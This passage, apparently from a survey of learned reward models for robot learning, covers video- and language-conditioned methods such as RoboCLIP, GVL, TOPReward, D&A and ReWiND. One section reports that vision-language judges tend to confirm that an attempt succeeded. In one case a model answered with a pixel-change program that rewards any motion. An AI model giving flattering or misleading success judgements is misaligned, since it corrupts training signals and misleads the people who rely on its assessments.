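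This is good evidence for transfer between bodies, but it doesn't bear on transfer between goals. In the formula $R(s, g)$, XIRL generalises only over $s$. The embedding $g$ is a constant, fixed by demonstrations of a single task, so a second task needs a second set of videos and another round of training.

### RoboCLIP: one demonstration and no reward training

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, skip reward training altogether. They use S3D, an existing network that learned from clips of people doing everyday activities, each with a description. S3D gives a video and a matching sentence similar embeddings, so the goal can be either a demonstration or a sentence. The robot gets nothing until the last step $T$ of its rollout, and then it gets

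$$r_T = z^d \cdot z^v$$

where $z^d$ is the embedding of the goal, $z^v$ is the embedding of the whole rollout, and the dot product measures how well they match.

In three simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark with goals given in words, such as "robot closing green drawer", policies trained with RoboCLIP earned more than twice the true reward of two imitation-learning baselines, even though the baselines had access to the simulator's exact state. RoboCLIP also did better when the goal was a phone video of somebody opening a fridge, used to train a simulated arm to open a door, or a stock animation of a hand pressing a button.

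Comparing whole videos seems to teach the policy how the demonstrator moved as well as what was achieved. In one demonstration in a simulated kitchen, the robot reached a sliding cabinet in a wide arc, and the learned policy copied the arc. In another, the demonstrator twirled the robot's wrist while opening a hinged cabinet. The policy missed the handle but twirled anyway, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. Whether this is a strength depends on what the user wanted. Somebody who only wants the cabinet open doesn't need the twirl, and the reward model can't distinguish the parts of a demonstration that are the goal from those that aren't.

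Another test supports the use of video. When Sontakke and colleagues replaced S3D with CLIP and compared only the last image of the rollout with the sentence, the reward was useless. But using several demonstrations worked worse than using one, perhaps because the average of their embeddings may not match the embedding of any successful rollout.

RoboCLIP trains for a fixed number of steps, and the researchers then use the true reward to pick the best policy. A user who needs RoboCLIP because there is no true reward would have to choose by watching the robot. On harder tasks, such as turning on a faucet, the policy sometimes approached the object but failed to finish. One robot demonstration with recorded actions was enough to fix this.

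### Order as a training signal

A single reward at the end of an episode does little to show which of the policy's 128 steps were useful. Later methods score every step, and they learn to do this largely from the order of frames in successful demonstrations.

*Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) introduces a reward model that takes its goal as a sentence and trains on captioned robot videos. One part of the loss raises each video's score for its own caption and lowers it for the captions of other videos. The other part penalises any drop in score as a successful video plays. If the scores after four successive frames are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the drop from 0.5 to 0.4 adds a penalty of 0.1, before weighting. Training uses failed attempts only as mismatches, so the loss does not push their scores to rise.

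Alakuijala and colleagues trained each Meta-World policy for as long as it takes to solve the task with the benchmark's hand-written reward. With a reward model trained on videos of all 50 Meta-World tasks, the policies succeeded 78% of the time on 25 tasks, compared with 58% for a reward given only on success. They then trained the model on 40 tasks and tested it on six others, where the policies succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 41% for the success-only reward. RoboCLIP, fine-tuned on the same 40 tasks, reached about 50%.

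Transfer across robots was weaker. A version trained on 698,000 recordings of real robots from many laboratories, of which only 0.33% showed the type of arm in the simulator, reached 63% against 58% on the 25 tasks. Each figure has an uncertainty of about four points, so the gap could be due to chance. But on tasks that both rewards solved, the policy needed about half as much practice with the learned one. In all these experiments, the policy received the true success signal as well as the learned reward, so the method still needed a way to recognise success, and the learned reward mostly made the search for it faster.

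Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, return to goals in pictures but give the model three of them: the first image of the attempt, the current image and the goal image. If these are frames $i$, $j$ and $g$ of an expert's video, the correct progress is

$$\delta = \frac{|j-i|}{|g-i|}$$

so frame 20 of a clip that runs from frame 10 to frame 50 counts as a quarter done. Because the model knows where the attempt began, its measure does not have to be symmetric as VIP's distance does. It predicts a bell curve over progress instead of one number, and the reward is the centre of the curve minus a penalty for its width, which discourages the policy from seeking out images where the model is uncertain.

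PROGRESSOR is distinctive because it keeps training the reward model while the policy trains. An untrained policy produces scenes that no expert video contains, and the model may greatly overestimate progress in them. Ayalew and colleagues therefore add a correction they call push-back. Whenever the model predicts progress $\mu$ for a frame from the robot's own attempts, training pulls the prediction towards $0.9\mu$. A frame scored at 0.80 moves towards 0.72, then towards 0.65, while continued training on expert videos counteracts this decline for frames that look like the expert's.

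One reward model, trained on 100 expert rollouts for each of six Meta-World tasks, beat three other learned rewards on most of the tasks. In drawer opening and hammering, it overtook them using only 10% of the training budget. *ProgAgent* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that learn one task after another, but pushes predictions for the agent's own rollouts towards zero progress with high uncertainty.

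In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) mark where each stage begins in demonstrations of multi-stage tasks. Opening a door, for example, consists of reaching the handle and then pulling. Their model, REDS, has a short written instruction for each stage. During a rollout, it picks the stage whose instruction best matches the recent images and scores progress within that stage.

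The training target is the number of the current stage, which rises as the task advances. Kim and colleagues do not make the reward equal this number. They minimise a distance that depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between the two,

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for perfect correlation and about 0.71 for none. A second term requires later frames of expert videos to score higher than earlier ones, so that the reward also rises within a stage. On unseen rollouts of the door task, the distance to Meta-World's hand-written reward was 0.49, which implies a correlation of about 0.52. The best of three other learned rewards had a distance of 0.56, or a correlation of 0.36.

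REDS also worked on a physical robot that had to pick up a table leg, insert it and screw it in. After 150 practice attempts, the average number of completed stages rose from 1.10 to 2.45, while two other learned rewards produced almost no improvement. The model still had trouble with small visual changes, such as the leg turning.

### How new the new goals were

All of these methods generalise in some sense, but their tests varied different things, and some test tasks closely resembled training tasks.

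| Method and test | What was new | Closest match in the training videos |
|---|---|---|
| DVD, changed scenes | Colours, camera angle, layout | The same tasks in the original scene |
| DVD, other tasks | Task | Opening the same drawer; similar human actions in the encoder's data |
| XIRL | Body | The same task with three other bodies |
| RoboCLIP | Robot, scene and task | Everyday human activities |
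| Video-Language Critic, six tasks | Task | 40 other tasks from the same simulator |
| Video-Language Critic, real-robot videos | Scene and, mostly, robot | A wide mix of real robot tasks |
| REDS | Task | The same or a similar object, and the same kind of movement |
| PROGRESSOR, simulation | Nothing but the policy's own mistakes | The same six tasks |
| PROGRESSOR, physical robot | Robot, scene and task | People working in kitchens |

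REDS has the most striking result on new tasks, but those tasks are also among the most similar to the ones used in training. Kim and colleagues trained it on opening a door, opening a drawer and closing a drawer. They then used it, with new instructions but no further training, to reward policies for closing a door and closing a window. The policies did as well as those rewarded by a version trained on the target task, and sometimes better. But the training tasks already included the door and the closing movement, so closing a door only recombines familiar parts, and closing a window adds one new object. Kim and colleagues limit the claim to unseen tasks that "share properties with training tasks". They also expect trouble when the background or camera angle changes a lot.

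Alakuijala and colleagues made a harder test by holding out every fifth Meta-World task in alphabetical order, which prevents anyone from choosing easy ones. Closely related tasks can still end up in both the training and held-out sets, because Meta-World has many pairs such as opening and closing the same door. The main comparison also leaves out four of the ten held-out tasks because even training with the hand-written rewards did not solve them.

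The physical-robot test of PROGRESSOR is probably the best evidence that human videos alone can produce a reward for new goals. Ayalew and colleagues trained the model on about 1.29 million frames of people in kitchens and did not adapt it to the robot. For each of four tasks, they recorded 20 successful and 20 failed demonstrations and used the reward to weight each moment in imitation learning. Policies trained with these weights succeeded more often on all four tasks than policies trained with weights from VIP or R3M, with 20 trials per task. As in VIP's own robot experiments, the reward was only used to reweight recordings, so the test does not show whether it would remain reliable with a policy that explores.

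None of these experiments does much to test the argument that a picture leaves out order and manner, because a photograph could define goals such as closing a drawer, turning a faucet and sweeping debris into a zone. The main evidence that a video conveys manner is the copied arc and twirl in the RoboCLIP experiments, and this evidence comes from watching a few policies rather than from a measured comparison.

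### When a rollout goes wrong

XIRL, Video-Language Critic, PROGRESSOR and REDS all rely on the order of events in successful demonstrations, and three of them explicitly train scores to rise with time. Later frames in a good demonstration are usually closer to the goal. But if a robot pulls a drawer halfway out, loses its grip and knocks the drawer shut, the score should fall, and no successful demonstration contains an example of that. Liang and colleagues found that none of the 27 reward models they tested reliably tracked when a task went backwards.

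Experiments suggest that a reward model does worse when it learns only from successful demonstrations. TCN, an older method that learns from the timing of expert frames and never updates on the robot's attempts, failed at all six of PROGRESSOR's simulated tasks. Without push-back, PROGRESSOR did much worse at opening a door and at hammering. REDS improved when Kim and colleagues added unsuccessful rollouts to its training. When the images in those rollouts no longer match a stage's instruction well enough, the labelling procedure marks that stage as failed and assigns all the remaining frames to it, so the target stops rising with time. XIRL assumes that every demonstration succeeds, and *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) extends its setting to demonstrations that may not complete the task.

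Comparing whole videos avoids the assumption about time but does not solve the problem of failures. DVD's mismatched pairs show different tasks, and rarely a failed attempt at the same task. A robot that reaches for the drawer and misses by two centimetres may therefore look more like somebody closing a drawer than like any of the other tasks in training. S3D's training data contained no robot failures either, which may be why some of RoboCLIP's policies approached an object and stopped.

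Push-back replaces one assumption with another, namely that whatever the robot does is worse than what the expert did. This is true early in training but becomes false as the policy improves. On the simple task of reaching a position, the policy peaked after about 10% of training and then got worse. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back had begun to penalise behaviour that was already close to the expert's. Push-back also changes the reward model learned from the expert videos as training proceeds, so success with it is weaker evidence that a single fixed model can score many goals.

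A score that rises with progress does not suit tasks with repeated movements. Someone who stirs a pot ten times brings the spoon back to the same place on every turn, so one image can correspond to 10% progress or to 90%. Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable for such tasks. A model that takes in the whole video could in principle count the turns, and Alakuijala and colleagues give this as a reason for scoring sequences of frames. However, their model samples only 12 frames from each video.

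## The view that a general vision-language model can score any goal put into words

Most of the reward models in the previous section learned to measure progress from videos researchers had picked for that purpose. Other researchers think this training is largely unnecessary. A general vision-language model has already trained on an enormous number of images and texts from the internet, so it should be able to recognise an open drawer or a folded shirt. To score a new goal, the user only has to describe it in a sentence. A general model used as a reward without further training on robot data is called a zero-shot reward model.

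Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, give practical reasons for wanting a general model that needs no further training. Such training requires varied robot recordings with labelled failures, which are hard to get. It also requires a model with open weights, which rules out many of the most capable ones. Engineers have to repeat the training for every new base model, but they can reuse a prompt unchanged. If this view is right, robot rewards improve whenever general models do.

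### Matching images to sentences

The early versions used CLIP, which gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. In Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, the basic reward is the similarity between the two:

$$R = \mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the embedding of the current image and $\mathbf{g}$ is the embedding of the goal sentence, both scaled to length 1. The reward is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

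The similarity also depends on things that have nothing to do with the goal, such as the floor. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore offer an optional correction that uses a second, "baseline" sentence. If the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". With $\mathbf{b}$ as the baseline's embedding and $\mathbf{p}$ as the point closest to $\mathbf{s}$ on the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, the reward becomes

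$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha\,\mathbf{p} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \rVert^2$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the plain similarity again. Setting it to 1 keeps only the image's position along the line, which removes anything that doesn't distinguish a kneeling robot from a robot in general. Values in between mostly worked better than either extreme, perhaps because keeping only that position also removes some information that matters.

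In the main test, a simulated humanoid had to take up eight poses, each described in one sentence. One of the researchers judged the videos, and a rollout counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. With the plain similarity as its reward, the humanoid learned to kneel, sit in a lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits, all with 100% success. Success was 64% for hands on hips and zero for crossed arms and for standing on one leg. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for the humanoid because it has round feet. The other two poses look a lot like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not detect the difference.

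CLIP also needed images that resembled its training data. With the simulator's original graphics, kneeling succeeded 36% of the time. More realistic colours and textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle then raised it to 100%.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compare the goal with other goals instead of a baseline. They compute

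$$p = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{g}/\tau)}{\sum_{g'} \exp(\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{g}'/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over the goal and a set of alternatives, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. The agent gets a reward of 1 if $p$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the similarities to "open drawer", "closed drawer" and "mug on table" are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and $\tau$ is 0.05. The raw numbers are close together, but $p$ for the open drawer is 0.67, which passes a threshold of 0.5. The price is that someone has to supply a sensible list of alternatives. In these experiments, they came from goals already known to be achievable in the same environment.

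Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an Android device. The true reward, which the agents never received during training, rose along with the CLIP reward but stayed somewhat lower. The researchers saw no over-optimisation within their training budget. The wording of the goal made a large difference. For opening apps, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because captions usually describe pictures and rarely give commands.

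Both groups found that larger models gave better rewards. When Baumli and colleagues increased model size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the reward became more accurate and the agents performed better. Rocamonde and colleagues tried four sizes of CLIP on the kneeling task. The reward's agreement with human labels improved gradually with size, but the policy succeeded 0% of the time with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. Results like these are much of why people expected the approach to keep improving.

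### Shuffling the frames

Later vision-language models can process a whole video and answer in text, so one could show them a rollout and ask how complete the task is at each frame. Ma and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro while developing Generative Value Learning (GVL), but the model tended to return steadily rising percentages whatever the robot did. This may be because its training videos were always in order, so it could estimate progress from the order of the frames alone.

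GVL removes this cue by shuffling the frames:

$$v_{1:T} = M\big(g,\, o_1,\, \text{shuffle}(o_{1:T})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the vision-language model, $g$ is the goal, $o_{1:T}$ are the video frames, and $v_{1:T}$ are the estimated percentages of the task completed at each frame. The model also receives the true first frame, $o_1$, labelled as such. Without it, the direction of time could be ambiguous, since a video of someone opening a drawer, played backwards, looks like someone closing it.

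The model scores 30 frames in a single answer, so each estimate can take the earlier ones into account. This context is essential, since on one large robot dataset GVL's value-order correlation fell from 0.74 to −0.08 when the model scored frames one at a time.

Ma and colleagues tested GVL on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets. With goals in words, it mostly recovered the right order of the frames, while the scores of LIV, VIP's successor, were close to random. For datasets without written instructions, they used the last frame as a goal image, and GVL was only slightly better than LIV. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, the median correlation was 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one demonstration of the same task with its correct percentages. Videos of people doing the task also helped.

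GVL can detect failures indirectly. Failed attempts often contain repeated or irregular movements, which are hard to put back in order, so a low correlation suggests that the attempt failed. On six simulated tasks, this rule classified 71% of rollouts correctly, compared with 62% for asking the same model directly whether the robot had succeeded. Only a third of the rollouts that the model labelled as successes when asked directly were actually successes. The model must therefore have been biased towards answering "success", although the paper says it was biased towards "failure". The rule could still miss a robot that smoothly puts the wrong mug in the drawer, because the video might be easy to put in order.

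On a physical robot, Ma and colleagues used GVL, with one example in the prompt, to give more weight to useful moments in recorded demonstrations. Compared with plain imitation, success rose on four of seven tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two, with ten trials each. It fell on opening a drawer (from 6 to 4 out of 10) and removing gears (from 7 to 4.67, counting partial successes). Those tasks also had the lowest correlations, because the overhead camera did not show enough detail to judge progress, so the correlation was of some use in identifying where GVL would do worse.

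### Reading the probability of "True"

GVL works much worse with open models than with Gemini. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspect that open models understand the videos reasonably well but are bad at writing a consistent set of numbers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and their method reads these probabilities directly instead of asking the model for numbers. This requires access to the probabilities.

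The TOPReward prompt contains the video so far, a statement that it shows a robot completing the given task, and a request to decide whether the statement is true. The reward is

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid o_{1:t},\, g)$$

where $o_{1:t}$ are the frames up to time $t$. If the probability of "True" goes from 0.02 to 0.10 to 0.60 as a drawer opens, the rewards are −3.9, −2.3 and −0.5.

To draw a progress curve, Chen and colleagues rescale the values within each rollout so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The three rewards above become 0, 0.47 and 1. A failed rollout also gets a 1 somewhere after rescaling, so only the raw values can be used to compare rollouts.

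With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward reached a value-order correlation of 0.94 on 497 successful rollouts, and GVL reached 0.32. TOPReward's result is less impressive than it looks, because the method shows the model longer and longer videos in their original order, and Liang and colleagues showed that elapsed time alone is enough for a perfect correlation.

Chen and colleagues therefore also paired videos with the wrong instructions. The average reward was −1.68 for the right instruction and −5.04 for a wrong one, or typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The score clearly depends on the goal, but one can't read these percentages as actual probabilities of success, because a task that the robot has completed typically gets only about 19%.

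Wrong instructions are probably easier to spot than failed attempts at the right task. The researchers tested detection of failed attempts on 150 successes and 129 failures. They combined the rise in the model's preference for "True" over "False" with its answer to a separate yes-or-no question about the whole video. This gave an AUROC of 0.94, about the same as the 0.93 of Robometer, which was trained on robot data. They also used TOPReward to weight recorded demonstrations for six tasks on a small robot arm. Scores improved on all six, for example from 7 to 10 out of 10 for placing a doll in a box.

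TOPReward is sensitive to prompt formatting. Wrapping the same prompt in the format that chat models use reduced Qwen's average correlation from 0.945 to 0.500. Google's interface requires such a format, which may be why TOPReward did worse than GVL with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some newer closed models, including Gemini 3, don't provide their probabilities. TOPReward users may therefore be unable to switch to the best available model, which was supposed to be one of the main attractions of zero-shot rewards.

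### The tendency to assume success

In April 2026, Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for rewards at each time step for "unfolding the shirt". Every reward should have been low. Instead, the model wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between consecutive frames and scaled the result from 0 to 1. The robot would have earned reward for any visible movement, whether or not it unfolded the shirt.

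They call this confirmation bias and attribute it to training on human feedback, which makes models less likely to contradict a user. The instruction implies that the robot is unfolding a shirt, and the model's output agrees. This example is only one video, but there is much broader evidence for the tendency.

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had 14 model configurations judge about 1,300 recorded attempts by software agents at tasks on websites and desktop computers. The models recognised most successes but only 34% to 78% of failures. GPT-5 was the best at recognising failures. Models often wrote reasoning that justified a flawed attempt. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped little, because the most common verdict on many failed attempts was wrong.

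Splitting the judgement into two steps helped the models catch failures. The model first describes what good behaviour would look like, having seen only the task and the opening screen, and then judges the attempt against that description. With this method, GPT-5 caught 87% of failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 76%, up from 55%. The models became slightly worse at recognising successes.

Andrade and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to assemble a stand and hang a tool on it. A vision-language model monitored the arm and could make it replan. With ordinary judgements, the success rate fell from 24% to 16%, because the model rarely flagged errors. With the two-step version, it rose to 32%.

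General models sometimes underrate successes as well as overrate failures. Lee and colleagues show that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google designed for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was meant to put it, but 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened the drawer as instructed. Overrating failures is probably more harmful for training, given what Lin and colleagues found when they flipped rewards at random.

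### Describing the video before judging it

The name of Memmel and colleagues' method, D&A, stands for "describe and assess". If knowing the goal distorts how a model sees the video, then the model should describe the video before it knows the goal. In outline,

$$r_{1:T} = A\big(g,\, D(o_{1:T})\big)$$

where $D$ turns the video into text and $A$ turns that text and the goal into scores. No robot training is involved, only a series of prompts:

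1. The model sees the instruction and the video and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. In a fresh context, the model sees the video and the object list but not the instruction. It describes each sampled frame, and the prompt tells it not to judge what the robot is trying to do.
3. In another fresh context, the model gets the instruction and the descriptions but not the video. It writes a success criterion, which is a description of the scene once the task is fully complete.
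4. In the same answer, it scores every frame from 0 to 100% against that criterion. The scores may fall again, and they are all zero if the objects that the task needs are absent.

The method typically samples only a few frames, such as eight, and fills in the scores between them by interpolation.

The first step is needed because a description written without the instruction can leave out the detail that matters. If the task is to fetch a particular book, "a book with an orange spine" may be useless to a model given only the title. The list conveys some information about the instruction, since its wording follows the instruction's level of detail, but Memmel and colleagues argue that the describer still can't tell which objects are relevant. That seems fair for the shirt, because a list containing "shirt" doesn't show whether the robot should fold or unfold it.

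In one of their examples, a robot has to turn on a light bulb. Success requires the bulb to be lit, with the cord plugged in and the switch on. According to the description, the gripper touches the switch but the bulb stays dark, then the other arm touches the bulb, and finally both arms retreat. The scores climb to 30, fall, recover briefly to 25 and end at 0. These drops would be unexpected from a model that assumed success.

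### Which part does the work

Memmel and colleagues tested which steps matter by removing some of them and measuring how well the final scores ranked good, mediocre and failed rollouts of unfamiliar tasks. They used a form of Kendall's tau to measure the ranking and Gemini 3.7 Flash as the base model.

| Success criterion | Separate description | Object list | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.486 |
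| Yes | No | No | 0.561 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.343 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.546 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.457 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.626 |

These numbers don't match the paper's summary of them. In the text, the gain is 0.18 from the success criterion and 0.26 from the full method, but the differences in the table are 0.075 and 0.14. As percentages of the starting value, the differences are 15% and 29%, which don't match the text either. The table is probably more reliable, and by its figures the full method helps about half as much as stated in the text.

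The separate description is the central idea of D&A, but on its own it makes the scores clearly worse, and it improves them only when combined with the object list. Adding only a success criterion to an ordinary prompt gives slightly more than half of the total gain, with one call to the model and no separate description. This fits the results of Andrade and colleagues, whose method also has the model describe what success looks like but shows it the task throughout.

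### Training robots with D&A

The strongest result comes from a robot arm in a kitchen, which had to "put the fruit in the bowl". The fruit was a banana, but the existing policy kept grabbing an ice cream cone that was also on the counter, and it succeeded 10% of the time. Memmel and colleagues then trained the policy by trial and error with the D&A scores as the reward, and after about 90 minutes it succeeded 100% of the time. With TOPReward as the reward instead, the success rate ended at 5%, because picking up the cone also earned a high reward.

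The robot experiments with GVL and TOPReward only reweighted recordings, whereas this experiment let the policy explore. It covers a single task, though, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. D&A used Gemini 3 Flash by default, while TOPReward, which could not have used Gemini 3 for the reason given above, ran on an open Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. Some of the difference may therefore come from the base models. The algorithm also kept the original policy frozen and only learned how to steer it. That works well when the policy can already pick up a banana and mostly needs to stop choosing the cone, but the result is weaker evidence about learning a new skill from scratch.

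Two further experiments trained a two-armed robot on recorded data. In the first, the robot had to move a red book from a shelf to a grey box. Imitating a mix of good and mediocre demonstrations gave 20% success, and using D&A to identify the better actions gave the best result of the methods compared. In the second, the robot had to pull a particular book off a shelf. Imitating all the data worked fairly well but was slow, and filtering with D&A cut the average time of a successful attempt from 28.5 to 18.8 seconds.

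D&A works in text, so it can also generate explanations of what went wrong. Memmel and colleagues gave these explanations to a language model that controls a simulated robot by writing code and can retry after a failure. The language model solved 51.4% of the starting situations with the explanations, compared with 40.6% when it received only a success or failure result for each attempt.

### Whether better models give better rewards

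The prediction from the CLIP experiments, that more capable models give better rewards, has so far held for D&A. Memmel and colleagues tested D&A with 28 models, and its tau on the unfamiliar tasks rose from 0.38 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.73 with Gemini 4 Argon. GVL improved much more slowly with more capable models, and TOPReward got worse. The benefit of a more capable model therefore seems to depend a lot on the method used to get a reward from it.

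Plain prompts also work better as models improve, so the extra steps in D&A may eventually stop being worthwhile. With Gemini 4 Argon, D&A was no better than a plain prompt on those tasks. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google had trained Argon on the test data, since D&A still helped a lot on their own new benchmark. They also show examples where Argon or GPT-6 Astra, given a plain prompt, scores failed rollouts highly, so the newest models are still biased towards judging attempts successful.

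### Cost and delay

A CLIP reward takes one pass through a fairly small network, whereas scoring a single rollout with D&A took 24 to 58 seconds and cost 1.5 to 6 cents, depending on the Gemini model. Scoring 10,000 rollouts would therefore cost $150 to $600, which is cheap compared with paying people to label them. The delay is a bigger problem, because scoring those rollouts one after another would take roughly three to seven days. An engineer can score recorded data in parallel, but a robot that learns as it acts may have to wait for each result.

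D&A and GVL also need the finished video, so they can't warn a robot that an attempt is going wrong. TOPReward's raw score can, but the model has to run again for each new stretch of video.

Faster models may solve much of this. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a Google model that tracks a robot's progress from live video, with a claimed delay of under a second. It places a frame in the correct fifth of the task 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for even guessing, so its output is informative but a rather coarse reward. Google built the model specifically for robots, so it only partly supports relying on general models.

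### Goals that are hard to put into words

A sentence can also be a poor way to state the goal. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that rewording the same goal alone can change a model's verdict on the same video from failure to success. Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) raised the concern that the more complex the task, the more likely one sentence is to leave out something the user cares about. They suggested using models that first discuss the goal with the user, and checking the trained agent independently.

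Exact positions are especially difficult to score. Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that D&A can't give a finer reward than its descriptions allow, and they name precise spatial relationships and distances as weak points. Suppose a mug has to stand at a particular spot on a shelf. The description "the mug is near the left edge" fits many positions, and the scoring step can't distinguish them because it doesn't receive the video. Even if a goal image showed the exact spot, D&A would have to turn the image into words and would lose that detail.

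Numbers are less of a problem when they are visible in the scene. In another D&A example, a robot had to measure out exactly 16 g of coffee beans and stopped at 14.8 g. The model read the weight off a digital scale, and the final score was 92%, almost exactly 14.8 divided by 16. Without the scale, the description would probably have mentioned only a bowl with some coffee beans in it.

Sometimes a goal is worded clearly, but the model's visual perception isn't good enough to score it. For example, "arms crossed" is a clear goal, but the humanoid never learned it. A goal image wouldn't necessarily fix this, since a model that misses a small difference in the video may also miss it when comparing the video with a picture.

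## The view that one model must be trained on robot successes and failures

General vision-language models too often score a failed attempt as a success. Better prompts reduce this tendency, but some researchers think the underlying problem is the training data, which contain few examples of robots dropping a mug, missing a handle or opening the wrong drawer. A general model therefore has little chance to learn how these attempts differ from successful ones. These researchers train one model on successes and failures from many robot tasks, and expect it to score new tasks without further training. They usually start from a general model. A robot-trained reward model is a vision-language model trained further on robot videos labelled with progress, success or preference.

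### Why robot failures are scarce

Open X-Embodiment, a public collection from many laboratories, contains about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. Nearly all of them succeed, because people mostly use such data to train robots by imitation and don't want them to imitate failures. This makes the collection awkward for training a reward model. If every training video deserves 5 out of 5, a model can reach zero error by answering 5 every time.

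Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, contrast robots with language models, for which bad examples are easy to produce. A computer can generate thousands of flawed answers in parallel, and people can judge them by reading. A robot failure takes time to produce and may break something, and laboratories often filter failures out of the data they release.

### Turning successes into failures

One solution is to make failures out of successful videos. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) plays part of each video backwards. Suppose a 10-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup, and the gripper closes on the cup at frame 6. The algorithm plays frames 1 to 6 and then frames 5, 4 and 3, so the robot seems to take hold of the cup and then let it go. The target score rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and then falls to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. In general, if the video has $T$ frames and the reversal starts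 after frame $i$, the $j$-th reversed frame has the target $(i-j)/T$.

Lee and colleagues use two other methods for RoboReward. In one, they cut successful videos short but keep the instruction. If the instruction is to put a pepper in a pot, a clip that ends with the pepper still in the gripper shows an unfinished attempt, which might deserve a 2 out of 5.

They also keep the whole video and change the instruction. In one example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. The same video is only a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot moved the right object to the wrong place. If the instruction was to clean the pot, the video is a complete failure. ReWiND uses a simpler version, setting the target to zero at every frame when a video is paired with another task's instruction.

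### What rewinding adds

ReWiND's own network is small. Frozen networks encode the images and the instruction, and training changes only the part that combines them into a progress score. The training data were five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated Meta-World tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment.

To test the model on failures, Zhang and colleagues collected failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts of 17 other Meta-World tasks and checked whether the model's scores ranked them correctly. The rank correlation was 0.82, but fell to 0.56 when they trained the model without rewinding. The test rollouts came from policies making their own mistakes, so what the model learned from reversed videos carried over to ordinary failures.

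Another of their experiments shows why successful videos alone are a poor test of a reward model. ReWiND marks only the first frame with its position in time, to prevent the shortcut that GVL avoids by shuffling frames. When the researchers marked every frame, scores on successful videos of new tasks followed the frame order more closely (0.85 instead of 0.79), but the model became worse at ranking good and bad rollouts (0.71 instead of 0.82).

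ReWiND's scores were also useful for training policies. On eight new Meta-World tasks, policies trained with ReWiND reached 79% success, about twice the rate with Video-Language Critic as the reward model. On a physical robot with two arms, an hour of practice raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. Two of these tasks were in the training data, and the other three involved a cluttered scene, a new spatial arrangement or new wording.

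The model still needed demonstrations from the environment where it would be used. Without the demonstrations from Meta-World, its rank correlation on the failure test dropped to 0.18. ReWiND therefore generalises to new tasks in a familiar environment much better than to a new environment. A person also had to tell the robot when it had succeeded, because the range of scores varied too much between new tasks for a single threshold to identify success.

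### RoboReward

RoboReward covers many more robots and scenes. Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset they used in Open X-Embodiment and added rollouts from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies and score the results from 0 to 100. RoboArena has natural failures, but they all come from one robot platform. Including the clipped and relabelled videos, the training set has 45,072 pairs, each with a rollout and its grade, and 7,337 of them came from RoboArena.

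The grades describe only how things stand at the end of the video:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed |
| 2 | There is a small but insufficient change towards the goal |
| 3 | There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | The result is nearly right but misses one minor requirement |
| 5 | The result meets every requirement |

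The researchers chose five grades after an experiment in simulation. Policies learned much faster from a learned reward for progress than from one for success or failure. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people can assign them more consistently.

A general model does much of the labelling. GPT-5 mini describes each successful video and plans other instructions that the same video would fulfil to different degrees. A text model then writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini rejects any whose grade does not fit the video. This process is too slow to run while a robot is learning, so Lee and colleagues use its output to train two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. RoboReward therefore learns about failure partly from the kind of model it is meant to improve on. The researchers acknowledge that some labels may be wrong and rely on strict filtering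 and RoboArena's human scores to limit the effect of these errors.

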